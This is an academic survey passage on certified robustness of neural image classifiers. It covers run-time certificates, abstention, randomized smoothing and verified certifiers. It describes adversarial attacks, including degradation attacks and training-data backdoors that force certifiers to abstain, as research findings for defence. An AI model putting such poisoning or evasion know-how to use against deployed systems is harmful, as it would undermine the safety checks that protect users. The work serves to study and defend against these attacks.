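Both local and global robustness treat inputs within ε of each other as equivalent. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small changes that alter the digit a person sees but not the network's output. For each of 100 test images, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original towards it within the permitted radius. They also made some of the altered images by hand. An attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit.

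At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of the images and the manual method on 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the images from the program and only 12% of those made by hand. The 87% was still valid, because certified accuracy measures agreement with the labels of the original images. On the images made by hand, the network was wrong because it kept its original answer, as its certificates guaranteed.

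These images violate the assumption in Mangal and colleagues' theorem that the true class stays the same within ε. Mangal and colleagues defend it partly by citing evidence that examples of different classes in standard data sets lie well apart. But that separation does not show that every image within ε of an example belongs to the example's class.

A global property does not solve the problem and can even require a mistake. If a 3 and a 5 lie within ε of each other, a network that satisfies the plain definition must misclassify at least one of them. Under the abstention definition, it must either misclassify at least one or return ⊥ for at least one.

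A radius of 0.4 is large, since it lets a mid-grey pixel become almost black or almost white. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, far larger than the certified radii of 0.5 or 1 that are common there. They expect the problem to appear in photographs once networks become robust at larger radii. On digits, though, they found that even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary networks.

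The assumption can also fail in the other direction, when a verifier reports a violation that an expert would not consider a mistake. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, describe a 0 that also looks like a 6. If a slight change makes the network answer 6, the network violates local robustness even though its answer is reasonable. They used a group of other networks in place of an expert and accepted any label that about 30% of the group chose. Across all the networks and radii they tested, this method classed 5.7% of the digit counterexamples and 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 counterexamples as false alarms. The paper's headline figures of 6.9% and 1.95% match the results for one network on each data set. They also checked those two networks' counterexamples by eye, and their counts give higher rates of 11.4% and 5.7%. So even at radii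 of only 0.03 and 0.05, a network can lose some certified accuracy for answers that an expert would accept.

A better measure of distance would solve both problems if it always placed two inputs of the same class closer together than two inputs of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself. Given such a distance and a single labelled example of each class, one could classify every new input correctly by assigning it to the class of the nearest example.

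## How can a system certify each answer as it is given, or abstain?

A radiologist cannot tell from one answer whether someone altered the scan before it reached the network. A run-time certifier checks each input as it arrives. If it can prove that the network gives the same class throughout the ε-ball around that input, the system returns the class. Otherwise, it abstains by returning ⊥.

### A ball around the received input

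The system never sees the original input x. It sees only the received input x̂, so the certifier has to draw the ball around x̂. This is enough to prove the result by Mangal and colleagues described earlier:

1. Suppose the attacker changed x by at most ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so x lies in the ε-ball around x̂.
2. The certificate covers every input in that ball. It therefore covers x, although nobody knows which point of the ball x is.
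3. So F(x) = F(x̂), and the system returns the class that the underlying classifier F gives the original.

An attacker who stays within ε can force an abstention by moving the input close to a decision boundary, but cannot make the system return a class other than F(x). The certifier needs no labels, so it works on inputs whose true class is unknown. As with any robustness certificate, the certified class may be wrong.

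The first step assumes that distance is symmetric, which is not true for some kinds of change. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, therefore have the certifier cover the "inverse ball", which contains every original input that the attacker could have changed into the received one. For example, if an attacker can insert up to three words into a text, the certifier has to check every version of the received text with up to three words deleted.

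Certifying at half the attacker's radius is enough for the abstention definition of global robustness, but a designer who wants every answer to match F's answer on the original input has to certify at the full radius. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who can change the input by 1.5 can move −0.4, which F assigns to B, to 1.1. A system that certifies at 0.75 answers A at 1.1, but one that certifies at 1.5 abstains.

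### How a GloRo Net decides when to abstain

Leino and colleagues build the certifier into the network as one extra output and call the result a GloRo Net. This network requires a Lipschitz bound K_i for each logit i.

Multiplying the operator norms of the layers' weight matrices gives a bound for the whole network. A matrix's operator norm (for the ℓ2 norm, also called its spectral norm) is the largest factor by which multiplying by the matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs. The constants that a layer adds cancel out because they are the same for both inputs, and a ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If two layers have norms 2 and 3, the bound is 6, so an input change of length 0.1 becomes at most 0.2 after the first layer and at most 0.6 after the second.

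For an input x, the system then does the following:

1. It runs the network to get the logits y₁, …, y_m. Let j be the class with the largest logit.
2. It computes a logit for ⊥, which is y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε).
3. It returns j if y_j is greater than y_⊥, and ⊥ otherwise.

Within distance ε, the predicted class's logit can fall by at most K_jε, and a rival's logit can rise by at most K_iε. The formula adds both amounts to the rival's logit, so if the predicted class's logit exceeds y_⊥, no rival's logit can overtake it within that distance.

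By Leino and colleagues' Theorem 1, if the system returns a class, that class is F(x), and F is locally robust at x with radius ε. The first part holds because the abstention logit y_⊥ is at least as large as the logit of every class other than j = F(x), so only j's logit can exceed it. The proof of the second part starts by assuming that the system returns j and that x′ is any point within ε of x.

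- Since y_j > y_⊥, we have y_j − K_jε > y_i + K_iε for every rival i.
- The logit of j at x′ is at least the left side, and the logit of i at x′ is at most the right side.
- So j also has the largest logit at x′, and F(x′) = j.

In the one-dimensional example, the logits are x for A and 0 for B, so K_A = 1 and K_B = 0. With a certification radius of 0.75, the system computes these values:

| Input | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of ⊥ | Output |
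|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.75 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | ⊥ |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | ⊥ |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | −1.25 | B |

The system abstains whenever |x| is at most 0.75. (At exactly 0.75, the ⊥ logit equals the predicted class's logit.) Any two inputs that get conflicting answers are therefore more than 1.5 apart.

By Theorem 2, any GloRo Net that certifies at ε/2 is globally robust at ε under the abstention definition. The earlier midpoint argument for abstention applies because F is locally robust at radius ε/2 wherever the system returns a class (Theorem 1).

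This system satisfies global robustness, a 2-safety property, without comparing two runs. For each input it answers, the certifier proves that the underlying classifier F assigns the same class throughout a ball around that input. The balls around two close inputs overlap, so if the system answers both, it gives them the same class. The guarantee applies only to the system that can abstain by returning ⊥, because F itself still changes class at its decision boundary.

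### A tighter bound for each pair of classes

Adding K_i and K_j assumes that a single change to the input can have the worst possible effect on both logits at once. Bounding the difference between the two logits directly is often better. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) compute this bound by multiplying together the norms of all layers except the last and the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

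Suppose the earlier layers have a combined bound of 2, and the last layer's rows for two classes are (3, 4) and (3, 0). The rows have lengths 5 and 3, so the separate bounds on the two logits are 10 and 6, which sum to 16. The difference between the rows is (0, 4), which has length 4, so the bound on the difference between the logits is 8. If the predicted class leads by 4, the certified radius is 4/16 = 0.25 using the summed bound and 4/8 = 0.5 using the bound on the difference.

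Tobler and colleagues compute these bounds once, after training, and reuse them for every answer. Because the bounds hold everywhere, their certifier can check an answer using only the logits and ε, without the input.

### Training with an answer that is always wrong

Adding ⊥ to an ordinary network is of little use, because the Lipschitz bounds are so large that the network nearly always outputs ⊥. Leino and colleagues therefore train the network with ⊥ included as a class that is never the correct label. The usual training procedure then penalises the network on every example unless its answer is correct and certified. Training can reduce this penalty by increasing the predicted class's lead or by making the Lipschitz bounds smaller.

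A loss with two terms gave better results. One term rewards correct predictions by the underlying network, and the other penalises the difference between the network's output with and without ⊥. A weight sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

Training reduced the Lipschitz bound by several orders of magnitude. For their CIFAR-10 network, Leino and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 15.8 from the product of layer norms, and a search for the steepest slope found 11.0. The true Lipschitz constant lies between these values, so the upper bound was fairly close. They estimate that replacing 15.8 with 11.0 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%.

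The drawback is longer training. Training the GloRo Net took about 92 minutes (800 passes through the training data at 6.9 seconds each), while training an ordinary network of the same design took under four minutes (115 passes at 1.8 seconds each).

### Can one bound serve the whole input space?

A local Lipschitz bound covers only the ball around one input, so it can be much smaller than a global bound and might certify more inputs. Leino and colleagues' Theorem 3 shows that a global bound can certify the same inputs if the function is allowed to change. If a two-class network's local bounds certify a finite set of inputs at radius ε, then another function classifies those inputs the same way and can be certified on all of them at ε with a single global bound.

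1. Two certified inputs with different classes are more than 2ε apart, by the same midpoint argument.
2. Give every point in the space the class of the nearest certified input. A point on the resulting boundary is equally far from two nearest inputs of different classes. Since those two are more than 2ε apart, the point is more than ε from both, and from every other certified input.
3. Let g(x) be the distance from x to this boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. Moving x by some distance changes g by at most that distance, so g has a global Lipschitz bound of 1.
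4. At every certified input, g is more than ε away from 0. With a bound of 1, no change of up to ε can alter its sign, so the global bound certifies the input.

The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists. The function matches the original network on the chosen inputs but may differ elsewhere. Even if training found it, the product of layer norms might overestimate its Lipschitz constant. The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, since GloRo Nets certified more CIFAR-10 images than the best earlier method, which used local bounds.

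### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier that one can run many times, whereas the Lipschitz approach requires access to the weights and a network trained for the purpose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f. Its output g(x) is the class that f is most likely to return when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x.

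Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns the same class for every change to x with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.73. If nothing is known about the other classes, p_B could be as large as 1 − p_A. The formula then simplifies to the earlier σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which gives 0.64.

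The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud, and changing x by δ shifts the whole cloud. We know how often f returns A on the original cloud, but not where in space it does so. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side the cloud is leaving. For that f, the probability of A after the shift is

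Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so A keeps its majority for every other f too. The worst f is a possible classifier, so p_A alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

The one-dimensional example classifier has such a boundary. With σ = 1, it returns A on 97.7% of the noisy copies of the input 2. The formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2, which is the exact distance to the boundary.

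Cohen and colleagues also point to a later result that connects smoothing to Lipschitz bounds. If p(x) is the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has the Lipschitz bound 1/σ for any f. This score is 0 where A loses its majority, so if it starts at Φ⁻¹(p_A), A keeps its majority within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The noise sets this bound, so f does not have to learn a small Lipschitz bound as a GloRo Net does.

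### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it for each input:

1. It runs f on a small number of noisy copies and picks the most common class.
2. It runs f on many new noisy copies and counts how often that class comes up.
3. From the count, it calculates a lower bound for p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. It returns the class if the resulting radius is greater than ε, and ⊥ otherwise.

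The second step uses new copies to avoid a bias. If it reused the copies from the first vote, a class that won that vote partly by luck would seem more probable than it is.

For the input 2 in the example, about 977 of 1,000 noisy copies get A. With α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.958, which reduces the radius from 2 to about 1.7. With 100,000 copies, the radius is about 1.97. Taking more samples lets the system answer more inputs. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to hide details of a user's input, since an observer cannot tell apart inputs that get the same answer. On a medical classifier with σ = 1, increasing the samples per query from 1,000 to 5,000 cut abstentions from 8.1% to 3.6%.

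The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not f. The received-input argument therefore shows that the returned class matches g's answer on the original input.

### A small chance of error on every query

Each smoothing certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, so a system that answers a million queries with α = 0.001 may issue up to 1,000 wrong certificates on average. With α = 0.01, as in Jin and colleagues' experiments, the average may be up to 10,000. Most of these would do no harm unless someone had altered the input. But an attacker may be able to submit the same borderline input repeatedly, with the system drawing new noise each time. After 1,000 attempts at α = 0.001, the chance of at least one wrong certificate could be as high as 63%.

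Setting α to one in a billion keeps the chance of even one wrong certificate in a million queries below 0.001. When all n noisy copies agree, the lower bound for p_A is α^(1/n), which changes slowly with α. The largest possible radius therefore falls only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ with 100,000 copies, and from about 2.5σ to 2.0σ with 1,000.

The larger cost is the number of runs. Leino and colleagues timed both methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

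| | GloRo Net | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The weights, and training with ⊥ | Only the ability to run the classifier on noisy inputs |
| Runs of the network per answer | 1 | Up to 100,000 |
| Time for 10,000 images | 0.4 seconds | 36,845 seconds (over ten hours) |
| Chance that a certificate is wrong | 0, in exact arithmetic | Up to α per query |
| Which classifier it certifies | The network itself | The smoothed classifier |

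Smoothing took about 3.7 seconds per image, which is acceptable for a hospital scan but too slow for a car's camera image. But smoothing usually certifies more inputs, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge, and it can use larger networks because it places no limits on the design of the base classifier.

### Replacing the certificate with a cheap test

Most inputs to most systems are unaltered, so running a network thousands of times to protect each one may be wasteful. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a proxy certificate, a test that needs far fewer runs. In its main version, the system picks a class by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and approves the class if the class's score on that copy exceeds a threshold, for a total of 51 runs.

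The work goes into choosing the threshold beforehand, on a few hundred unlabelled inputs of the kind the system will receive:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each of these inputs. If it succeeds, no allowed change can flip the answer, so approving that input is never a mistake.
2. Run the cheap test on one noisy copy of each remaining input, and count every approval as a possible mistake.
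3. Choose the lowest threshold at which such approvals are rare enough.

"Rare enough" has to allow for attacks, because the calibration inputs are clean and future inputs may not be. An attacker who changes the input can raise the chance that a noisy copy passes the test, but smoothing theory gives an upper bound on the increase. To keep the mistake rate below α for changes of up to r, the rate on clean inputs has to stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this limit is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5.

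The method counts one extra mistake as a precaution, so 500 calibration inputs allow 12 possible mistakes at r = 0.14 and just one at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 the limit is below 0.1%, which the extra mistake alone exceeds, so the test has to reject everything. This explains why the basic method gives no results at r = 0.75 in Zargarbashi and colleagues' tests on ImageNet. A variant that runs 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input works at that radius with a larger network, and it adds no computation to later answers.

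A system can use the test alone, or it can run the full certificate whenever the test rejects an input. At r = 0.14 on ImageNet, the options compared as follows:

| Method | Runs per image | Share of images approved | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | Each input |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | The average over inputs |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 829 | 72.4% | The average over inputs |

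The last row is higher than the first because the proxy approves some images that the full certificate would reject.

The guarantee is weaker than the one smoothing gives. On average over future inputs, at most a share α are approved even though an attacker has flipped their class. Because α is a share of all inputs, α = 5% could mean that almost 9% of approved inputs have a flipped class when the system approves 56%. At r = 0.14, the measured rate was below α, at 2.3% of all inputs, and it also stayed under 5% against an attack designed for smoothed classifiers.

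The error limit is also an average, so mistakes can concentrate in one class. If a rare class makes up 2% of the inputs, the proxy could wrongly approve every one of them and still meet the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed α for particular classes, and that the guarantee assumes the attacker does not control which original inputs arrive. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who picks a convenient starting input, as a malware writer can.

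So a proxy certificate supports a claim about averages, much as certified accuracy does, but not the claim that this particular answer would be the same for the original. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using it to audit large data sets, to monitor robustness, or to decide which inputs need the full certificate.

### Certifying part of an answer

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as "road" or "pedestrian". If only a few pixels are unstable, returning ⊥ for the whole image discards a mostly stable answer. Massena and colleagues instead calculate how many pixels could change class. Their stability measure uses the network's own answers on the image it receives as the reference, so it needs no labels and can run while the system is in use.

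A network that classifies each pixel and has a known Lipschitz bound L gives every pixel a certified radius, which is the top class's lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. Changing that pixel's class takes a change to the image of at least that length. If an attacker can change the whole image by at most ε, the network's output can move by at most Lε in total. Flipping several pixels means moving separate parts of the output, and in the ℓ2 norm the squares of these movements add up. The attacker can therefore flip a group of pixels only if the sum of their squared radii is at most ε².

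Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.2, and ε is 0.1. Each of the first three could change on its own. The squares of the first two radii add up to 0.0061, which is within the limit of ε² = 0.01, but adding the third gives 0.0125. At most two of the four pixels can therefore change at once, so at least half of the answer is stable. For a real image, the program sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squares until the sum exceeds ε². It can also do this for one region, such as the pixels labelled "pedestrian".

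The received-input argument also applies here. If the original image is within ε of the received one, the network's answers on the two images differ in at most the calculated number of pixels.

The Lipschitz calculation needs one run of the network and takes about 0.1 seconds for a street image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A smoothing method for segmentation took about a minute per image, around 600 times as long, to reach a similar certified accuracy. When Massena and colleagues applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, smoothing needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to give a better guarantee.

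The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that an attacker can distribute the change in the output over the pixels in any way, though many of these distributions may not correspond to any real change in the image. The gap between the certificate and what known attacks achieve widens as ε grows. Massena and colleagues had to leave out standard attention layers, which many recent networks use, because these layers have no global Lipschitz bound. They concede that smoothed versions of the best segmentation networks still do better when there is time to run the network many times.

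## What does abstaining cost, and how can run-time certificates go wrong?

When a system abstains, someone or something else has to deal with the input. The burden depends on how often the system abstains, and an attacker may be able to make it abstain more often. Abstaining also doesn't protect anyone if the certifier's code issues false certificates.

### Abstentions on unaltered inputs

Leino and colleagues write that a GloRo Net should ideally output ⊥ only for inputs that don't resemble real data. Published networks come close on handwritten digits but not on harder images. Tobler and colleagues trained one network each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and ran their certifier on unaltered test images. The last two columns follow from the percentages they published.

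| Data set and ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without abstaining | Abstentions | Accuracy where the system answers | Network's accuracy where the system abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 4.26% | 99.6% | about 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 16.35% | 95.1% | about 58% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 53.88% | 77.9% | about 40% |

Nobody had attacked these images, so every abstention on an image the network classified correctly is a loss. On CIFAR-10, the system withholds a correct answer for about 22% of all images. It also withholds many wrong answers, so the answers it does give are more accurate than the network's predictions over all images.

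### What the fallback has to absorb

The fallback is whatever takes over when the system abstains. If a person reviews these cases, the first problem is the workload. A clinic with 500 scans a day would have to review 21 at the MNIST abstention rate and 269 at the CIFAR-10 rate.

A second model can handle the volume, but it receives harder inputs than average. The last column of the table shows how poorly the original network does on them, so its uncertified answers would make a bad fallback. The second model must also be robust. Otherwise, an attacker can force the first model to abstain and then fool the second.

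A safe stop is a suitable response to abstention only if the machine can stop without causing danger and rarely has to. At the MNIST abstention rate, a network processing 30 camera images a second would abstain more than once a second, and a car that stopped each time would be unusable. Engineers would have to combine several images before deciding to stop, and that decision would need its own guarantee.

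In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) argue that any fallback with limited time or money sacrifices either integrity (giving the right answers) or availability (giving answers when users need them). For example, a spam filter that abstains on a message could deliver it, which lets some spam through, or hold it for review, which delays genuine mail.

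### Forcing abstentions with small changes

An attacker limited to changes of at most ε may still be able to force a sound run-time certifier to abstain. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated such attacks on some of the best certified defences of the time.

Suppose the one-dimensional example system certifies at a radius of 1.5, and that genuine inputs are always at least 1.6 from the boundary at 0. The system then answers every genuine input. If an attacker moves the input 2 to 1.4, the system abstains, because −0.1 lies within 1.5 of the received input and belongs to class B. But every genuine input within 1.5 of 1.4 lies between 1.6 and 2.9 and belongs to class A. The original input must therefore have been in class A, so answering A would have been safe.

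The network isn't locally robust at 1.4, so a better verifier would not help. Leino and colleagues conclude that every defence based on checking local robustness is over-cautious in this way, whether or not the check is complete. Avoiding the problem would require a description of which inputs are genuine, and nobody has one for images.

An input keeps its answer under every change of up to ε if its certified radius is more than 2ε, because such a change reduces the radius by at most ε and leaves enough to pass the check. If the example system's inputs are instead spread evenly from −10 to 10, it abstains on 15% of them without an attack. An attacker who can change each input by up to 1.5 can raise this to 30%.

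The same calculation works for smoothed networks, apart from sampling error. A system that certifies the CAT-RS network from Sun and colleagues' comparison at radius 0.5 answers correctly on 50.5% of unaltered images. If an attacker can change each image by up to 0.5, the system is guaranteed to answer correctly only on the 38.5% that are correct and certified at radius 1.

### Certifying at a larger radius

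One defence is to train the network so that as many inputs as possible have a certificate at radius 2ε, while the run-time check still uses ε. (Raising the run-time radius as well would make matters worse. If the example system certified at 3, it would abstain on 30% of unaltered inputs, and the same attacker could raise this to 45%.)

Abstaining lowers accuracy, and the loss is greater at larger radii. Leino and colleagues trained one GloRo Net on MNIST for a radius of 0.3 and another for 1.58. The first classified 99.0% of the test images correctly, and the second 97.0%. The loss is usually larger on photographs. On CIFAR-10, for example, AD-CERT's accuracy drops from 79% to 54% when the ℓ∞ radius rises from 2/255 to 8/255.

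Even then, the protection is incomplete. The second GloRo Net was both correct and certified at 1.58 on only 62.8% of the digits. If it checked at half that radius, an attacker with a budget of 0.79 might still be able to deny users a correct answer on the other 37%.

### Forcing abstentions with a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a network during training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign. Earlier backdoors made networks give wrong answers. Lorenz and colleagues studied one that makes the certifier fail to prove robustness, so the system abstains even if the network's prediction is right.

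Lorenz and colleagues considered two kinds of attacker. One supplies the finished network, as an outside contractor might, and the other can only add examples to the training data. They tested several data sets and network designs, concentrating on certifiers that enclose a network's possible outputs between linear bounds. Poisoning 1% of the data reduced the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. The existing backdoor defences they adapted had little or no effect.

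Certified accuracy does not reveal such a backdoor because the test images do not contain the trigger. The certifier still issues no false certificates. But if the share of certified inputs fell from 96% to 1%, the fallback would have to handle 99% of the inputs instead of 4%, about 25 times as many. A fallback planned around the abstention rate on a test set could therefore fail during an attack.

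A degradation attack works on a network trained without tampering, but only for inputs close enough to a decision boundary. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must influence the training, but the trigger can then work on inputs that would otherwise be far from any boundary.

### What abstaining can buy

Lipschitz certificates depend on small input changes having small effects inside the network. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) examines what is possible when this assumption fails. In the simplest version of its model, a small change to the input lets the attacker move the feature vector (the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer) any distance, but only along a randomly chosen direction.

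They prove that every classifier that must always name a class is vulnerable to this attacker. For at least one class, the attacker succeeds on nearly all examples with a probability of almost ½ or more. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw a ball in the feature space that is so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre.
2. Every point in the ball has a class. With two or more classes, at least one of them fills no more than half the ball.
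3. Take an example of that class. A point chosen at random from the ball has about an even chance, or better, of belonging to another class.
4. Choosing a random point amounts to choosing a random direction and then a distance. The attacker receives the random direction and is free to choose the distance, so the attack succeeds at least as often as the random point would.

Abstaining breaks the second step, because the classifier can return ⊥ ("don't know") on most of the ball. Balcan and colleagues analyse a classifier that finds the nearest training example in the feature space and returns its class if it is closer than a threshold τ, and ⊥ otherwise. To cause a wrong answer, the attacker has to move the feature vector to within τ of a training example from another class.

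A random direction is very unlikely to hit such a small target in a space with many dimensions. If the target is at distance D and the space has n dimensions, the probability is at most (cτ/D)ⁿ⁻¹ for some constant c. With n = 100 and τ a tenth of D, this bound is about 10⁻³⁰ even if c = 5. A smaller τ makes wrong answers rarer but abstentions more common.

The result depends on the attacker not choosing the direction in which the feature vector moves. An attacker who could move it anywhere would place it next to an example of the wrong class. Balcan and colleagues present the model as an abstraction, but real attacks usually search for the best direction.

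Their definition of robust error also counts an abstention under attack as a success for the defence. The attacker in this model can always force an abstention by moving the feature vector far from all the training data. So abstaining here protects the integrity of the answers but not availability.

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that a two-class classifier with a fixed decision boundary faces a trade-off between nominal and adversarial error, however its abstention region is chosen. The paper defines nominal error as the share of unaltered inputs on which the classifier is wrong or abstains, and adversarial error as the share of altered inputs it misclassifies. Enlarging the region increases nominal error, because the classifier abstains on more inputs it would have classified correctly, and reduces adversarial error, because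 it abstains on more altered inputs it would have misclassified.

In the one-dimensional example, inputs are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and an attacker can change each by 1.5. If the system never abstains, the attacker can force a wrong answer on 15% of inputs. If it abstains within 0.75 of the boundary, the attacker can force a wrong answer on 7.5%, and nominal error is also 7.5%. If it abstains within 1.5, the attacker can't force any wrong answers, but nominal error is 15%.

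The proof assumes that inputs of both classes occur in the added part of the region. If genuine inputs are always at least 1.6 from the boundary, abstaining within 1.5 adds no nominal error. The theorem also compares different regions around one fixed boundary. Better training can move the boundary or widen the gap around it, so a network that abstains less is not necessarily less robust.

### Three faults in one certifier

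A certifier can also issue false certificates. Tobler and colleagues found three faults in the program that Leino and colleagues published with their 2021 paper. The program sometimes computed Lipschitz bounds that were too small, and in one situation it compared the logits incorrectly. The paper's theorems are unaffected, because they assume that the bounds are correct.

The first fault concerned networks with small weights. To estimate how far a layer can stretch a vector, the program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the layer's weights and scaled the result back to length 1. It added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. If the length was much smaller than 10⁻⁹, the scaled vector came out too short and the estimated bound too small.

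To show the effect, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no special robustness, then rescaled its weights in a way that left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, compared with only 62.8% for the GloRo Net trained for that radius. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images the program had certified. Anyone who downloaded such a network and checked it with the program would have believed it was extremely robust.

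The second fault occurred when classes tied for the highest logit. The program should have excluded only the predicted class from its comparison, but it also excluded every other class with the same logit. If all the logits were equal, no classes remained to compare, and the program certified the answer at every radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so no positive radius is correct. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three of their image networks.

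The third fault came from rounding. Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which has limited precision and range. For networks with extremely small weights, the program rounded the Lipschitz bounds to 0. A bound of 0 means the output never changes, so the program certified every answer.

Tobler and colleagues reported the first two faults to the developers. The researchers think the original program is good enough for training, where an underestimate does little harm, but recommend a verified certifier for deployed systems where safety or security matters.

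### Approaching a layer's norm from above

Correcting the first fault would not have been enough, because the program estimated each layer's operator norm (its largest stretch factor) by power iteration, which never guarantees an upper bound. Power iteration starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's weight matrix and Mᵀ is its transpose (M with rows and columns exchanged). This gradually turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the current v. That factor cannot exceed the largest stretch factor, so the estimate approaches the norm from below.

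A sound certificate requires a bound at least as large as the true value. Leino and colleagues say that power iteration must run to convergence before the network is used, which makes the remaining error small. But if the random starting vector is at right angles to the direction of greatest stretch, the method may never find that direction.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which updates the matrix rather than a vector. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its operator norm. Each step replaces M with MᵀM, whose operator norm is the square of M's. After n steps, taking the square root of the new matrix's Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the original matrix's operator norm. The bound gets tighter with each step because the largest stretch increasingly dominates the others.

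Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so that its norm is 2. If power iteration starts from the vector (1, 1), the two methods give these estimates:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping power iteration early can lead to false certificates, while stopping Gram iteration early only makes the bound larger than necessary, which leads to more abstentions.

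### What the verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each part of the code must achieve, and Dafny checks a proof that it does. The main result is that if the certifier approves a list of logits at radius ε, any input for which the network outputs those logits keeps its class under every change of ℓ2 length up to ε. The proof covers both the code that computes the bounds and the code that checks each answer.

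The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions short, it truncates numbers to 16 decimal places at each step of Gram iteration, then adds an upper limit on the resulting error to the bound. It also rounds square roots up.

The proof assumes some mathematical results, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about norms that Gram iteration depends on. These are standard theorems, so they are unlikely to be a source of error. A more important limitation is that the certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, although Tobler and colleagues expect that supporting biases would be straightforward.

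On MNIST, the verified certifier approved 95.74% of the test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program on the same network. Known attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust, which left little room for improvement. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, and checking an answer took about 8 milliseconds.

On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 19 hours, and verified robust accuracy at ε = 0.141 was 35.95%. The original program reported only 0.22 points more, so verifying the code lowered the figure very little. More advanced networks had reached 78.1% at that radius with unverified certifiers. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the simple type of network, which may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10.

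### Rounding errors that remain

The Dafny proof describes the network as a function on real numbers, as do the other soundness proofs that Szász and colleagues warned about. The deployed network computes its logits in floating-point arithmetic and passes them to the certifier. If rounding changes the logits, the certifier may correctly approve values that the mathematical network would not have produced. The two networks may also assign different classes to an altered input. Tobler and colleagues leave this gap for future work.

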